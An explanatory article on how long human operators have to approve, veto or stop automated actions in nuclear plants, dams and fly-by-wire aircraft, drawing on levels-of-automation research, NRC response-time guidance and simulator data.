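# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control: how long operators have to stop an automated action in power plants, dams and fly-by-wire aircraft

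## What is the difference between approving an automated action and being able to stop it?

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, roughly defines automation as a device or system doing on its own a job that a person used to do. In power plants, dams and aircraft, a person usually stays responsible for the outcome, so designers have to decide what that person can still do about an action the machine is about to take. Some machines wait for permission, while others go ahead unless someone stops them within a limited time.

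*Plan or not* (2014), an experiment on urban search and rescue, included both kinds of control. A person who could see only a robot's video feeds helped it report on a set of rooms. Each time the robot finished an action, it beeped and gave the person ten seconds to choose the next one from a list. In one design, the robot had a plan and highlighted the next step, which it took if the person didn't answer in time. It could therefore move on while the person was looking away. In the other design, the robot kept waiting until the person chose.

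The main difference between approving an automated action and being able to stop it is what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. If the action needs approval, the system waits, but if the operator can only step in to stop it, the system goes ahead. Either default can be dangerous. A reactor can keep heating up while its cooling pump waits for approval, and a dam gate that opens by mistake without waiting can harm anglers downstream.

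### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually use three terms for these arrangements. Under human-in-the-loop control, the action does not happen until a person approves or performs it. Under human-on-the-loop control, the machine acts on its own while a person supervises and can stop or change what it does. Under human-out-of-the-loop control, nobody takes part in each action or stands by to stop it, though people may have set its limits in advance.

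The loop comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures the result. A person steering a boat by compass is the controller in such a loop. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues at MIT worked on supervisory control, in which a computer runs the loop alone for short periods and a person watches it, reprograms it or takes over. *Human control of AI systems* lists the supervisor's jobs as planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Intervening includes interrupting the automatic control in an emergency. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that supervisory control creates jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

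People who build simulations use "human-in-the-loop" in a related sense, for exercises in which a real person flies the simulated aircraft or directs the simulated traffic. The three-way split became common in the debate on autonomous weapons. A 2012 report by Bonnie Docherty for Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a person must start the action, can stop it, or has no part in it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued the same year, similarly separates weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected from weapons that pick their own targets. Within the second group, it distinguishes weapons that an operator can monitor and halt.

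A single system can switch between these categories. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the modes of Aegis, a US Navy ship-defence system. In "automatic special" mode, the whole weapon-delivery process is automatic except that an operator must press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the ship's defences act without the operator because there is too little time for a person to complete the response.

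Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply the same vocabulary to infrastructure. They would let a power grid balance its load within milliseconds with nobody in or on the loop, have a person supervise routine operation and predictive maintenance, and require human approval before restoring or rerouting a service after a failure. They add a "human-in-command" mode, in which people set goals, limits and thresholds for escalation, and the system operates within them. The most important distinction for them is that approval is part of the decision, whereas a supervisor can only override a decision the system has already made.

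### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which researchers still use. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they proposed it because people then tended to think of a system as either automated or not. In the simplified form that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki reprints, the levels are roughly as follows.

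1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries the suggestion out.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
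9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 5, 6 and 7 are the ones that matter for stopping an action. At level 5, the computer proposes an action but cannot carry it out until the operator approves, so if the operator is slow or absent, the only consequence is delay. At level 6, the computer announces the action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. The definition doesn't specify how long that is or guarantee that the operator has noticed the announcement. At level 7, the computer reports the action only after taking it, so the operator cannot veto it and can only halt whatever is still running or try to undo it.

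Inagaki places the limit of human authority between levels 5 and 6. The person keeps the final say up to level 5, but designs at level 6 and above depart from the principle, common in aviation research, that the human must always be the final authority. This division is correct for people who are busy, confused or looking at another screen, who are the people the time limit matters for. It seems a little strict for level 6 when a person answers in time, because that person does get the last word.

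Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, in work that Inagaki summarises, simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube, a leak between the reactor's coolant and its steam circuit. They modelled the tasks needed to shut off the flow in one pipe, such as sending the command, moving the valve and checking its state, and ran the sequence many times, varying the reliability of both the operators and the automation. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Plausibly, this is because a veto period removes the wait for permission but still requires someone to judge each announcement. The operators were simulated, so the ranking depends on the model's assumptions and may not hold for other tasks.

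In practice the levels can be hard to tell apart. Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot does not respond, takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. Inagaki puts it at level 6, while *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) puts automatic ground-collision avoidance at level 7. Either level is defensible, because the pilot gets a warning and a short time to respond, as at level 6, but prevents the takeover by making the manoeuvre first rather than by refusing it. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found only five of the ten levels in the data-analysis tools it covered. One tool, as the review describes it, proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline, which fits level 5 or level 6 depending on what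 the tool does if the user does neither.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the scheme by giving a system separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, instead of a single level overall. The collision-avoidance system in airliners, as Inagaki described it in 2003, detects other aircraft and works out an escape manoeuvre by itself, but it cannot fly the manoeuvre. It tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they should begin within five seconds.

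The split matters for override windows because automating information can take away the time to act on it. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. The sensors may detect the fire at once, but the fire bell does not ring until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. Designers delay the warning because an earlier bell could do more harm than good. The pilots keep full control of the aircraft throughout, but they do not decide when they learn of the fire.

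Aviation has its own terms for the two arrangements. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, wrote of "management by consent", in which the automation proceeds only with the pilot's agreement, and "management by exception", in which it proceeds unless the pilot objects. Consent corresponds closely to level 5. Exception is looser than level 6 because the machine does not have to announce each step or count down to it, and the pilot may only be watching. Consent requires the pilot's involvement and therefore some awareness of what is going on, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humanwashing*, but exception does not.

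### Ways of stepping in

"The operator can intervene" covers at least five different acts.

| Act | What the person does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Cancels an announced action before the machine carries it out | Clicking "cancel" while a laptop counts down to a restart |
| Interruption | Stops an action already under way | Pressing the emergency stop on an escalator |
| Suspension | Pauses an action or a timer, which can then resume | Pausing a washing machine to add a sock |
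| Override | Replaces the machine's command with their own | Pressing the accelerator while cruise control holds a lower speed |
| Inhibit | Blocks an automatic function in advance | Switching off the heating timer before a holiday |

Vetoes, interruptions, suspensions and inhibits leave the machine in different states. A veto stops the action before anything moves, but an interruption can leave a gate or valve partly open, which may be worse than fully open or fully shut. A suspension needs a rule for what happens next, because a paused timer may restart by itself. An inhibit lasts until someone removes it, and it typically fails because people forget to, as when a family comes home to a cold house because the heating was left disabled. Power plants use several of these at once. Some reactors, for example, count down before automatically releasing their steam pressure, and the operators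 can stop the count.

One control may also do more than one of these jobs. In the late 1970s the MIT group was building an experimental manipulator arm that could run a stored string of commands. Pulling on the control stick while the commands ran gave the operator manual control immediately, which is an override. Pressing the stop button froze the arm until the operator chose what to do next. The press was a suspension if the operator then signalled the arm to continue, or an interruption if the operator sent the system back to standby.

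### The parts of an override window

The override window is the time from the first usable notice of an automated action to the last moment when stopping it still prevents the harm. It has five parts: a notice, a time limit, a control for stopping the action, a default if the operator does nothing, and a point after which stopping no longer helps. In the version of the rescue experiment where the robot acted by itself, the beep and the highlighted step were the notice, the time limit was ten seconds, the list of actions was the control, and the default was to proceed. The point after which stopping no longer helps depends on the step. An operator can call a robot back from the wrong room and lose only some time, but calling it back doesn't help once it has fallen down a stairwell.

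The clock on the screen and the window itself are easy to confuse. Take a sorting machine that displays a message at second 0, starts its belt at second 10, and would carry a misplaced item into a cutter at second 15. The belt needs 3 seconds to come to rest, so the last useful moment to press stop is second 12. The operator can veto the start until second 10 and can interrupt the belt for 2 seconds after that. Now suppose another message covers the notice until second 4. The window is then

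(moment of harm − time the stop takes to work) − moment of first usable notice = (15 − 3) − 4 = 8 seconds,

although the machine counted down from ten. If the belt needed 6 seconds to stop, an interruption would always come too late and only the veto would help. The last useful moment would then be second 10, when the belt starts, and the window would shrink to 6 seconds. If the other message also covered the notice until second 10, there would be no window at all, even though the button worked and the machine had counted down its full ten seconds.

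### What the word "loop" leaves out

Wilson and colleagues argue against most uses of "loop" language because it confuses two meanings. Keeping a friend "in the loop" means passing on information without expecting anything back, while a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A system that only displays its results to a person can therefore pass as one that the person controls. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also see a legal incentive for it. As they read the EU's data protection law, some rights apply only when a decision is based solely on automated processing, so giving a person a nominal role can take a system outside those rules.

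In a survey of more than a hundred studies, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves a decision. But the survey does not show whether a supervisor with a stop button will press it in time, which has to be tested in experiments on supervisors.

The scale of levels has drawn similar complaints. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman calls it "mind-limiting" because a single line from human to computer implies that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designers to aim for a high degree of both. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan himself said the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation".

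The objection is weaker for physical plant than for software that scores loan applications. A dam or an aircraft has sensors, actuators and a real return path, and Wilson and colleagues themselves reproduce Sheridan's drawing of such a system as a genuine human in the loop. So the phrases are usable here as shorthand. They are still poor specifications, since "on the loop" covers an operator with ten minutes and a clear alarm as well as one with half a second and none. Wilson and colleagues ask who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether it has any effect. For a timed action, a precise description has to give:

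- the person responsible, and what else that person is doing at the time;
- the action the machine will take, and the signal that announces it;
- when the clock starts, how long it runs, and whether the person can see it;
- whether the control vetoes, interrupts, suspends, overrides or inhibits, and how long it takes to work;
- what happens if nobody answers;
- the last moment at which stopping still prevents the harm;
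- whether the machine can start the same action again afterwards.

For the sorting machine, "a human supervises the belt" would become something like this: the line operator, who also loads the hopper, sees a message ten seconds before the belt starts. One button cancels the start or, if the belt is already moving, halts it within three seconds. If the operator doesn't respond, the belt runs. A press after second 12 is too late for the first item. After any press, the belt stays off until the operator restarts it.

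## How do engineers work out whether there is enough time to step in?

Engineers compare the time available with the time required. The time available is how long the physical process allows before a response comes too late. The time required is how long people need to notice the problem, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it, plus the time their action takes to have an effect. A design can depend on a person only if

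detection + diagnosis + decision + action + time to take effect + margin ≤ time available.

The margin covers what the engineers could not predict about the other terms in the calculation. In nuclear engineering, "crediting" a manual action means counting on it in the plant's safety analysis. If operators would not have enough time to perform the action, engineers have to automate it or change the plant so that the harm takes longer to occur.

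The same test applies to stopping a machine. The emergency cooling pumps of a pressurised-water reactor can start by mistake and push in water that the reactor doesn't need. The water can fill the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds some steam to regulate the pressure, and then escape through a safety valve, which may stick open and drain the reactor's coolant. Operators have a few minutes, possibly less than ten, to recognise the false start and stop the pumps, according to an industry white paper that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2008), commented on in detail. The time available is roughly how long the pressurizer takes to fill. The time required includes checking that the reactor doesn't need the water, because stopping the pumps during a leak would be much worse.

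It also matters whether the time is counted from the start of the event or from the first indication of it. The white paper listed manual actions that US plants already count on operators to take in less than 30 or less than 15 minutes, and the NRC staff asked which starting point those times used. If an alarm sounds ten minutes after a fault, a 30-minute limit gives operators 30 minutes to respond when counted from the alarm, but only 20 when counted from the fault.

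Adding up separate stages is a simplification, because in practice the stages have no clean boundaries. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) point out in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* that operators often respond to symptoms before they have fully diagnosed the event, then use the plant's reaction to improve the diagnosis. They also memorise some immediate actions and perform them before opening a procedure. The sum is still useful, since each stage takes time from the same total.

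### Why an average response time is not enough

Suppose the median response to an alarm takes 30 seconds. Response times usually have a long tail, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take several minutes. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, often fits these times well. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.8, about two-thirds of responses take between 13 and 67 seconds. The median and standard deviation here are invented for illustration.

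The share of responses that miss a window of W seconds is then

1 − Φ((ln W − ln 30) / 0.8),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a certain value. For a 120-second window, the value is ln 4 / 0.8 = 1.73, and about 4% of a bell curve lies above 1.73.

| Window | Responses that come too late (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 92% |
| 30 seconds | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 19% |
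| 120 seconds | 4% |
| 300 seconds | 0.2% |

The mean response in this example is about 41 seconds, because slow responses pull it above the median. Almost one response in five would come too late for a 60-second window, even though the window is 19 seconds longer than the mean. For only 1% of responses to come too late, the window would have to last about 190 seconds, more than six times the median.

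The time an action takes to work shortens the window, as with the sorting machine's belt. If the harm is 60 seconds away and a valve needs 20 seconds to close, the operator has 40 seconds to start closing it, and the share of misses rises from 19% to 36%.

Making operators more consistent can help more than making them faster. Cutting the median response time from 30 seconds to 20 would reduce misses in a 60-second window from 19% to about 8%. Halving the spread but keeping the median at 30 seconds would reduce them to 4%. A 10-second window would still be too short in either case, because the median response would take at least 20 seconds.

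### How long reactor crews took in a simulator

Beare and colleagues measured how much response times vary between real crews, in a programme run by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Twenty-four teams from three electricity companies each faced ten faults in a full-scale simulator of a boiling-water reactor's control room. The tests took place during the teams' regular refresher training, and the teams did not know which fault would come next. The simulator's computer recorded every switch position, and the researchers timed each team from the first sign of trouble, usually an alarm, to the first significant action by any member.

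| Fault | First sign | Median (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel damage | Alarm for high radiation in the steam line | 7 | 22 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | Alarm for a stopped motor | 7 | 56 |
| Loss of off-site power | A loud bang from relays, then many alarms | 12 | 54 |
| Turbine trip | Alarm | 17 | 54 |
| Leak in a condenser tube | Alarm for impurities in the water | 75 | 321 |
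| Steam relief valve fails open | Alarm for high temperature | 89 | 349 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | A slowly falling number on a power meter | 185 | 386 |

The times roughly followed lognormal curves. Across all ten faults, the 95th percentile was two to eight times the median, which means a log standard deviation of about 0.45 to 1.3, so the invented 0.8 is realistic. When shutdown cooling failed, two teams acted within about a second and another took a minute. The researchers read the 95th percentiles from fitted lines, and with at most 24 teams per fault, those figures depend heavily on a few slow teams.

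The clarity of the signal seems to explain the differences between faults better than any other factor the researchers examined. A loss of off-site power is hard to miss and calls for a simple, immediate response. Someone has to walk to a back panel and read a temperature recorder to find out which relief valve has failed. The loss of condenser vacuum first appeared as flickering digits on a meter, and nobody knows how much of the three-minute median passed before the operators noticed them.

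In one of the faults, a failed controller sent the wrong amount of water to the reactor. Unless the operators took manual control in time, the reactor would shut itself down because the water level was too high. One team switched to manual after four seconds, before the alarm sounded, and needed to do nothing more. Eight teams were too slow, and the reactor shut down. The shutdown was the safe outcome, so being late was harmless, but the result shows that trained crews do not always act within the override window.

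Slow responses were mostly spread across teams, so extra training for a few slow teams would not prevent most of them. A team's speed on one fault was only weakly related to its speed on the next, and more experienced teams were only slightly faster. Engineers therefore have to allow for a slow response from any team.

These times are probably optimistic for a real plant. The teams had four or five people, where two or three usually run a reactor, and timing stopped when the quickest of them acted. Beare and colleagues calculate that at least one person in a team of four will be faster than average about 94% of the time. The crews were also expecting something to go wrong, unlike people who have watched a reliable system for months, and they knew that nobody was in danger. A quick first action is also weak evidence that the crew finished the job. Limited data on skipped steps gave an error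 rate of more than 5%, and the time test does not account for errors, so a crew with enough time may still fail.

### Fixed time rules

A simpler approach is to use one fixed time for every plant. In *Safety Related Operator Action*, Bott and Haas describe a "ten-minute rule" that US designers and regulators often used. Under this rule, no safety analysis could rely on an operator to act in the first ten minutes after an accident began. Bott and Haas could find no written statement of the rule or the reasoning behind it, and designers frequently used other times.

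An American Nuclear Society (ANS) working group began turning the rule into a standard in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, voted against the first draft in 1974. It wanted more automation and suggested much longer times, such as an hour. The working group accepted that it had no data to justify particular values, but it wanted interim criteria so that designers and regulators would not have to argue about each plant separately.

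Under the draft, designers were to calculate how long operators had to act by taking the time until the plant passed a design limit, then subtracting the delay before the alarm and the time the equipment needed to take effect. Suppose a fault will push a reactor past a design limit after 20 minutes, the alarm sounds after 1 minute, and the pump the operators would start needs 2 minutes to restore cooling. The operators then have 17 minutes after the alarm to finish the job. In the version that Beare and colleagues used, the designer had to reserve 5 minutes before the first action for a fairly common fault, 10 minutes for an infrequent one, and 20 minutes for the rarest and most dangerous, then add at least 45 seconds for each manipulation.

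If the job took three manipulations, the operators would need 7¼ minutes for a common fault, so the designer could leave it to them. For the most dangerous kind of fault they would need 22¼ minutes, so the designer would have to automate the job, even though the physical process takes the same time in both cases.

The simulator results did not fit these categories. Fuel damage, the only fault in the most dangerous category, had a reserve of 20 minutes, yet 95% of responses came within 22 seconds. The condenser leak had a reserve of 5 minutes, and the 95th percentile response time was slightly longer than that. Beare and colleagues concluded that setting different reserves for different categories was questionable. But their data could not settle the matter, because the main argument for a longer reserve is that people think less clearly under severe stress, which the simulator did not reproduce.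 A longer reserve for the worst accidents still makes sense if mistakes there do the most damage, but the severity of an accident is a poor guide to how long people need to recognise it.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) gave the minimum times a design had to provide before its safety analysis could rely on an operator to act. It applied to accidents that trigger an automatic reactor shutdown. The society did not intend these minimums as predictions of how long operators would take, or as targets for training. The 1994 document was a new edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, which the society had published in 1984.

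In 1995 the NRC's staff proposed endorsing the new edition, hoping to settle whether plants should automate certain urgent safety actions, a question open since 1978. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews such proposals for the NRC, advised against it because the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. The 1994 edition had an appendix explaining its time tests, so the committee presumably wanted the evidence behind the tests. It did not claim that the times were wrong. Its caution seems right, because every plant would copy the times into its own safety analysis, along with any mistake in them.

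The staff eventually closed the question without a time rule. They argued that the better training, plant-specific simulators, minimum staffing and new emergency procedures introduced after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had dealt with the concern, and that further rules on automation would not be worth their cost. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), but asked to see the staff's evaluation of the standard before any endorsement.

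ANS changed the standard's title in 2019 to *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*. The new edition's stated scope covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of manual actions, whereas the earlier scope was about minimum times. The emphasis has therefore moved from supplying those times towards explaining how a plant should find and maintain its own.

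Several countries use a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must do everything the plant needs in the first half hour of an accident. Operators can act earlier, but the safety analysis cannot depend on it. Thirty minutes is more than four times the longest 95th-percentile time in the Oak Ridge exercises, so it gives almost any crew time for a first action, though not necessarily for a long series of actions in several rooms. The rule requires more automation, and each added automatic function could start by mistake.

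US practice is more permissive. According to the white paper that the NRC staff reviewed, plants typically assume that operators can find and isolate a ruptured steam generator in less than 30 minutes, and some assume that they can switch off the reactor coolant pumps in less than 15. Boron absorbs neutrons and helps keep a reactor shut down. If it is accidentally diluted, the NRC expects operators to have 15 minutes between the alarm and when the shutdown is no longer secure.

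A fixed rule is easy to check and hard to dispute, which helps when a company wants to save money by assuming that operators act quickly. It works best as a first filter, because an action that passes may still take longer than the rule assumes. An action that fails a generous rule should be either automated or examined much more closely.

### Working out the time case by case

When fire damages the controls in a nuclear plant, someone may have to leave the control room and move a valve or open a circuit breaker by hand. The US nuclear regulator's guide to judging such actions, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NRC, 2007), sets out step by step how to calculate whether there is enough time.

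Analysts first work out how much time is available by calculating how the reactor will respond to the fire damage and when it will become too late to keep it in a safe shutdown state. They can make pessimistic assumptions, for example that the fire destroys everything in a room at once and the alarm comes late, or they can model the fire realistically and account for the uncertainty. A fire may close a valve at any moment, so analysts have to assume it does so when the crew would have the least time to reopen it.

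They then break the task into steps and estimate how long each one takes. In 2004 the NRC's project asked six experts to examine a task in which a fire threatens one of two cooling systems and two operators have to help switch the plant safely to the other.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The control room detects and locates the fire | 5 |
| Two operators reach the control room and collect the procedure | 3 |
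| They go to separate rooms and check their radios | 4 |
| The control room starts the second cooling system and stops the first | 1 |
| One operator opens three breakers so that the valves stay in position | 3 |
| The other closes a valve by hand | 4 |
| The first operator opens a pump's breaker in another room | 3 |
| The control room checks the result | 1 |
| Total | 24 |

Operating equipment takes less than half of the 24 minutes. Finding the fire, walking and talking take most of the rest, and an engineer who timed only the valve would leave that time out.

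Engineers then work out how much extra time, or margin, the crew needs. NRC separates a feasible action from a reliable one. If a crew succeeds within the time available in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but not reliable. A demonstration under normal conditions leaves out much that could slow people down in a fire, such as smoke, water on the floor, hoses across a corridor, a locked door or a breathing mask that makes it hard to speak on the radio. The right operator may also be at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds. The six experts estimated how much time each difficulty would add, and their totals for the 24-minute task ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, where the fire had already closed three valves, the time rose from 32 minutes to between 43 and 60.

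The experts concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC was considering a rule then but later dropped it. Its guide gives the factor of two as an example rather than a requirement.

For a short response, doubling leaves less margin than it seems to. In the invented example above, 60 seconds is twice the median, and 19% of responses take longer. If the plant tests only one crew, that crew may also happen to be fast. With the same spread, a second crew would take more than twice as long as the first about 27% of the time. Doubling is safer for a long task, because slow and quick steps partly cancel out. If a task had eight steps of similar length, each as variable as the invented response and independent of the others, only about 2% of attempts would take more than double the median. Real steps are not independent, however, since smoke or a confused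 supervisor can slow all of them.

Finally, a crew has to show that it can do the job. The NRC wants the plant to choose the crew at random, not pick the one that trained most recently, and to leave the tools wherever they would be in a real fire. Nobody should loosen stiff valves beforehand. The control-room staff should see the expected pattern of alarms on the training simulator and work out for themselves that they need to act. If the crew takes too long, the plant can move the equipment closer, choose another route or assign more people. It can also install fire barriers and automatic sprinklers instead of depending on the action.

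A hidden software defect can disable several identical safety channels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the operators may then be the backup. The same kind of defect can also start a safety system when it isn't needed. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Branch Technical Position 7-19, 2024) treats these failures as less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. Analysts can therefore calculate the consequences with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones. This usually gives operators more time to act in the calculation, but it removes the hidden margin that pessimistic assumptions provide, so analysts must account for the uncertainty elsewhere in the calculation.

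Reviewers of Appendix 18-A of the NRC's Standard Review Plan, its separate guidance on crediting operators in these cases, asked for more help with uncertainty in both the time available and the time required. NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) records that the staff changed the text in response but refused to extend the guidance to actions outside the main control room or outside the emergency procedures.

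Engineers can easily shorten the estimate of the time required by changing their assumptions, even if operators work no faster. The 2008 white paper used the ANSI/ANS-58.8 minimum of one minute per manipulation, and proposed counting opening two valves and starting a pump as a single manipulation if their controls shared one touch screen. The estimate for these three actions would be one minute on that screen and three minutes on separate panels. The white paper also argued that clear, distinctive alarms would let operators begin the right procedure with almost no diagnosis, so it allowed no more time for diagnosis than for one manipulation.

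The NRC staff called instant diagnosis unrealistic because an accident combined with a software failure would set off a cascade of alarms. The Oak Ridge results partly support this view. Operators usually took their first action within about a minute when signals were clear, but took up to five or six minutes when they were ambiguous, and a failure that also corrupts the operators' displays is likely to produce ambiguous signals. The staff also asked why the white paper left validation until after the plant was licensed, and what would happen if the crews proved too slow.

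### From reactors to cockpits and dams

The same test can be used for any machine, but not with the nuclear numbers. In a cockpit, the time available may be only a few seconds, as with a collision warning, so requiring one minute per manipulation would rule out almost everything pilots do. Engineers also cannot double the time available, so they have to shorten the time required, with an unmistakable warning, one memorised response and a control already in the pilot's hand.

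Slow responses matter more than the typical one. At Oak Ridge, about a quarter of the teams took 11 seconds or more to respond even to the fault that drew the fastest responses overall. Pilots with their hands on the controls may well be faster than a crew at a wall of panels, so those times should not be applied directly to aircraft. But a designer who assumes a single response time, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX, still has to know how many pilots would take longer. A simulator can measure this only if the pilots do not know what is coming, which is hard to arrange when they know they are being tested.

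Dam operators often have hours to step in, but travel and manual work may take up most of the time they need. In an invented example, a reservoir is 1.2 metres below the top of the dam and rising by 30 centimetres an hour when a gate fails to open, so the water will reach the top in four hours. Someone notices the alarm after 20 minutes and spends 30 minutes confirming it and calling a crew. The crew needs 75 minutes to drive there in the storm and 60 minutes to open the gate by hand. Another 30 minutes pass before enough water is flowing out to stop the rise. The total is 3 hours and 35 minutes, which leaves a margin of 25 minutes, and a single flooded road could delay the crew by that long.

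The NRC's method for fires suits this case better than a rule about control-room responses, because it accounts for travel, tools, radios and stiff valves. But an engineer has to repeat the calculation for each hazard at the dam. If a gate opens by mistake, the water may reach people downstream within minutes, and a crew that needs more than an hour to arrive cannot help them.

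## When should a machine wait for approval, allow a veto, or act at once?

Even when an operator would have time to step in, designers have to choose whether the machine waits for approval, counts down and allows a veto, or acts at once. The choice depends on four risks: the machine may act when it shouldn't, act too late, fail to act, or interrupt people so often that they ignore it or switch it off. Waiting for approval prevents many wrong actions but causes late and missed ones, and acting at once does the reverse.

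### Comparing the costs

The NRC's *Item B-17* includes a 1982 assessment of whether US reactors should automate more of the emergency actions that operators performed by hand. The staff assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in every 10,000 times they are needed, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful first phase of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on.

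Sensors sometimes give false signals, and a person can catch some of them. If missed actions were the only concern, the machine should always act by itself. Suppose a safety system produces 10,000 true signals and 1,000 false ones, and an operator has 60 seconds to answer each. As in the invented example in the last section, 19% of answers come too late. Of the answers that come in time, 1 in 100 is wrong, a rate taken from the NRC's figure for operators under stress. The results after 60 seconds would be roughly as follows.

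| Design | Needed action refused or failed | Needed action still waiting | Unneeded action goes ahead | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 82 | 1,900 | 8 | 11,000 |
| Allow a veto | 82 | 0 | 198 | 11,000 |
| Act at once | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Leaving interruptions aside, allowing a veto does the least harm here when neither missing a needed action nor taking an unneeded one is more than about ten times as bad as the other. The machine should act at once if a missed action is worse by more than that, and wait for approval if an unneeded action is. These thresholds depend on how reliable the signals are. With 10,000 false signals instead of 1,000, a missed action would have to be about a hundred times as bad as an unneeded one before acting at once became the better choice.

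The table understates one drawback of the veto, which is that the countdown delays every needed action by up to 60 seconds. The delay doesn't matter if the harm is still minutes away, but it matters a lot if the damage grows throughout the countdown.

The NRC's own estimate shows how little such numbers can be relied on. The staff calculated that more automation would spare the public about 7,800 person-rem of radiation over the remaining lives of the plants, at a cost of $72 million, or about 108 person-rem per million dollars. They called the uncertainties "very large" and said a closer analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to about 11,000 person-rem per million dollars. The calculation also appears to spread the operators' share of the risk over all emergency actions, including those that were already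 automatic. If the whole share came from actions operators took themselves, the same assumptions would make the benefit about five times as large.

So the failure rates are useful for seeing which costs matter, but not for settling a close case. Fortunately, many cases are not close.

### When the process is too fast for a veto

A steam turbine in a power station drives a generator, and the electrical load on the generator holds back the turbine's speed. If a fault disconnects the generator from the grid, that load disappears and the steam speeds up the turbine. Control valves should then cut the steam. If they don't, a separate overspeed trip shuts it off, typically when the turbine reaches about 110% of its normal speed. Without the trip, the turbine could break apart and throw heavy pieces of metal through its casing.

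The time available follows from the energy in the spinning parts. If the turbine and generator hold as much energy as the plant delivers in H seconds, and the steam keeps flowing at full power, then after t seconds

speed ÷ normal speed = √(1 + t/H).

For H = 4 seconds, a realistic value for a large machine, the turbine reaches 110% of normal speed after 0.8 seconds and 120% after 1.8 seconds, so an operator would have about one second to judge whether the signal was real. After a ten-second countdown, the turbine would be at 187% of normal speed if it hadn't already broken apart.

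If a boiler's flame goes out while its burners keep supplying fuel, the unburned fuel mixes with air in the hot furnace and can explode. With burners supplying 50 kilograms of coal a second, a ten-second veto period would add half a tonne of fuel to the furnace. The boiler's protection system therefore shuts off the fuel as soon as it detects that the flame is gone.

Designers still have to prevent false trips, since each one cuts off electricity and recovery may take hours. They commonly install three sensors and require two of them to agree before a trip. If each sensor had a 1% chance of giving a false signal in a year, and the sensors failed independently, the chance of two false signals in the same year would be about 0.03%. Like a human veto, the vote can block some false trips, but it takes only milliseconds. It helps much less if one cause, such as a bad calibration, affects all three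 sensors.

Operators of turbines and boilers usually have a button that triggers the trip by hand, but none that cancels it once the sensor readings agree. They regain control at the restart. After a fuel trip, for example, fans must blow the leftover fuel out of the furnace before anyone relights the burners. Letting the machine stop the plant and leaving the restart to people is often a good arrangement, because stopping is urgent and fairly safe, while restarting is dangerous and can wait.

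### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from high g-forces. Such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, manufacturer Lockheed Martin's account of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It acts without waiting for approval because an unconscious pilot cannot give it, but a conscious pilot can override the system.

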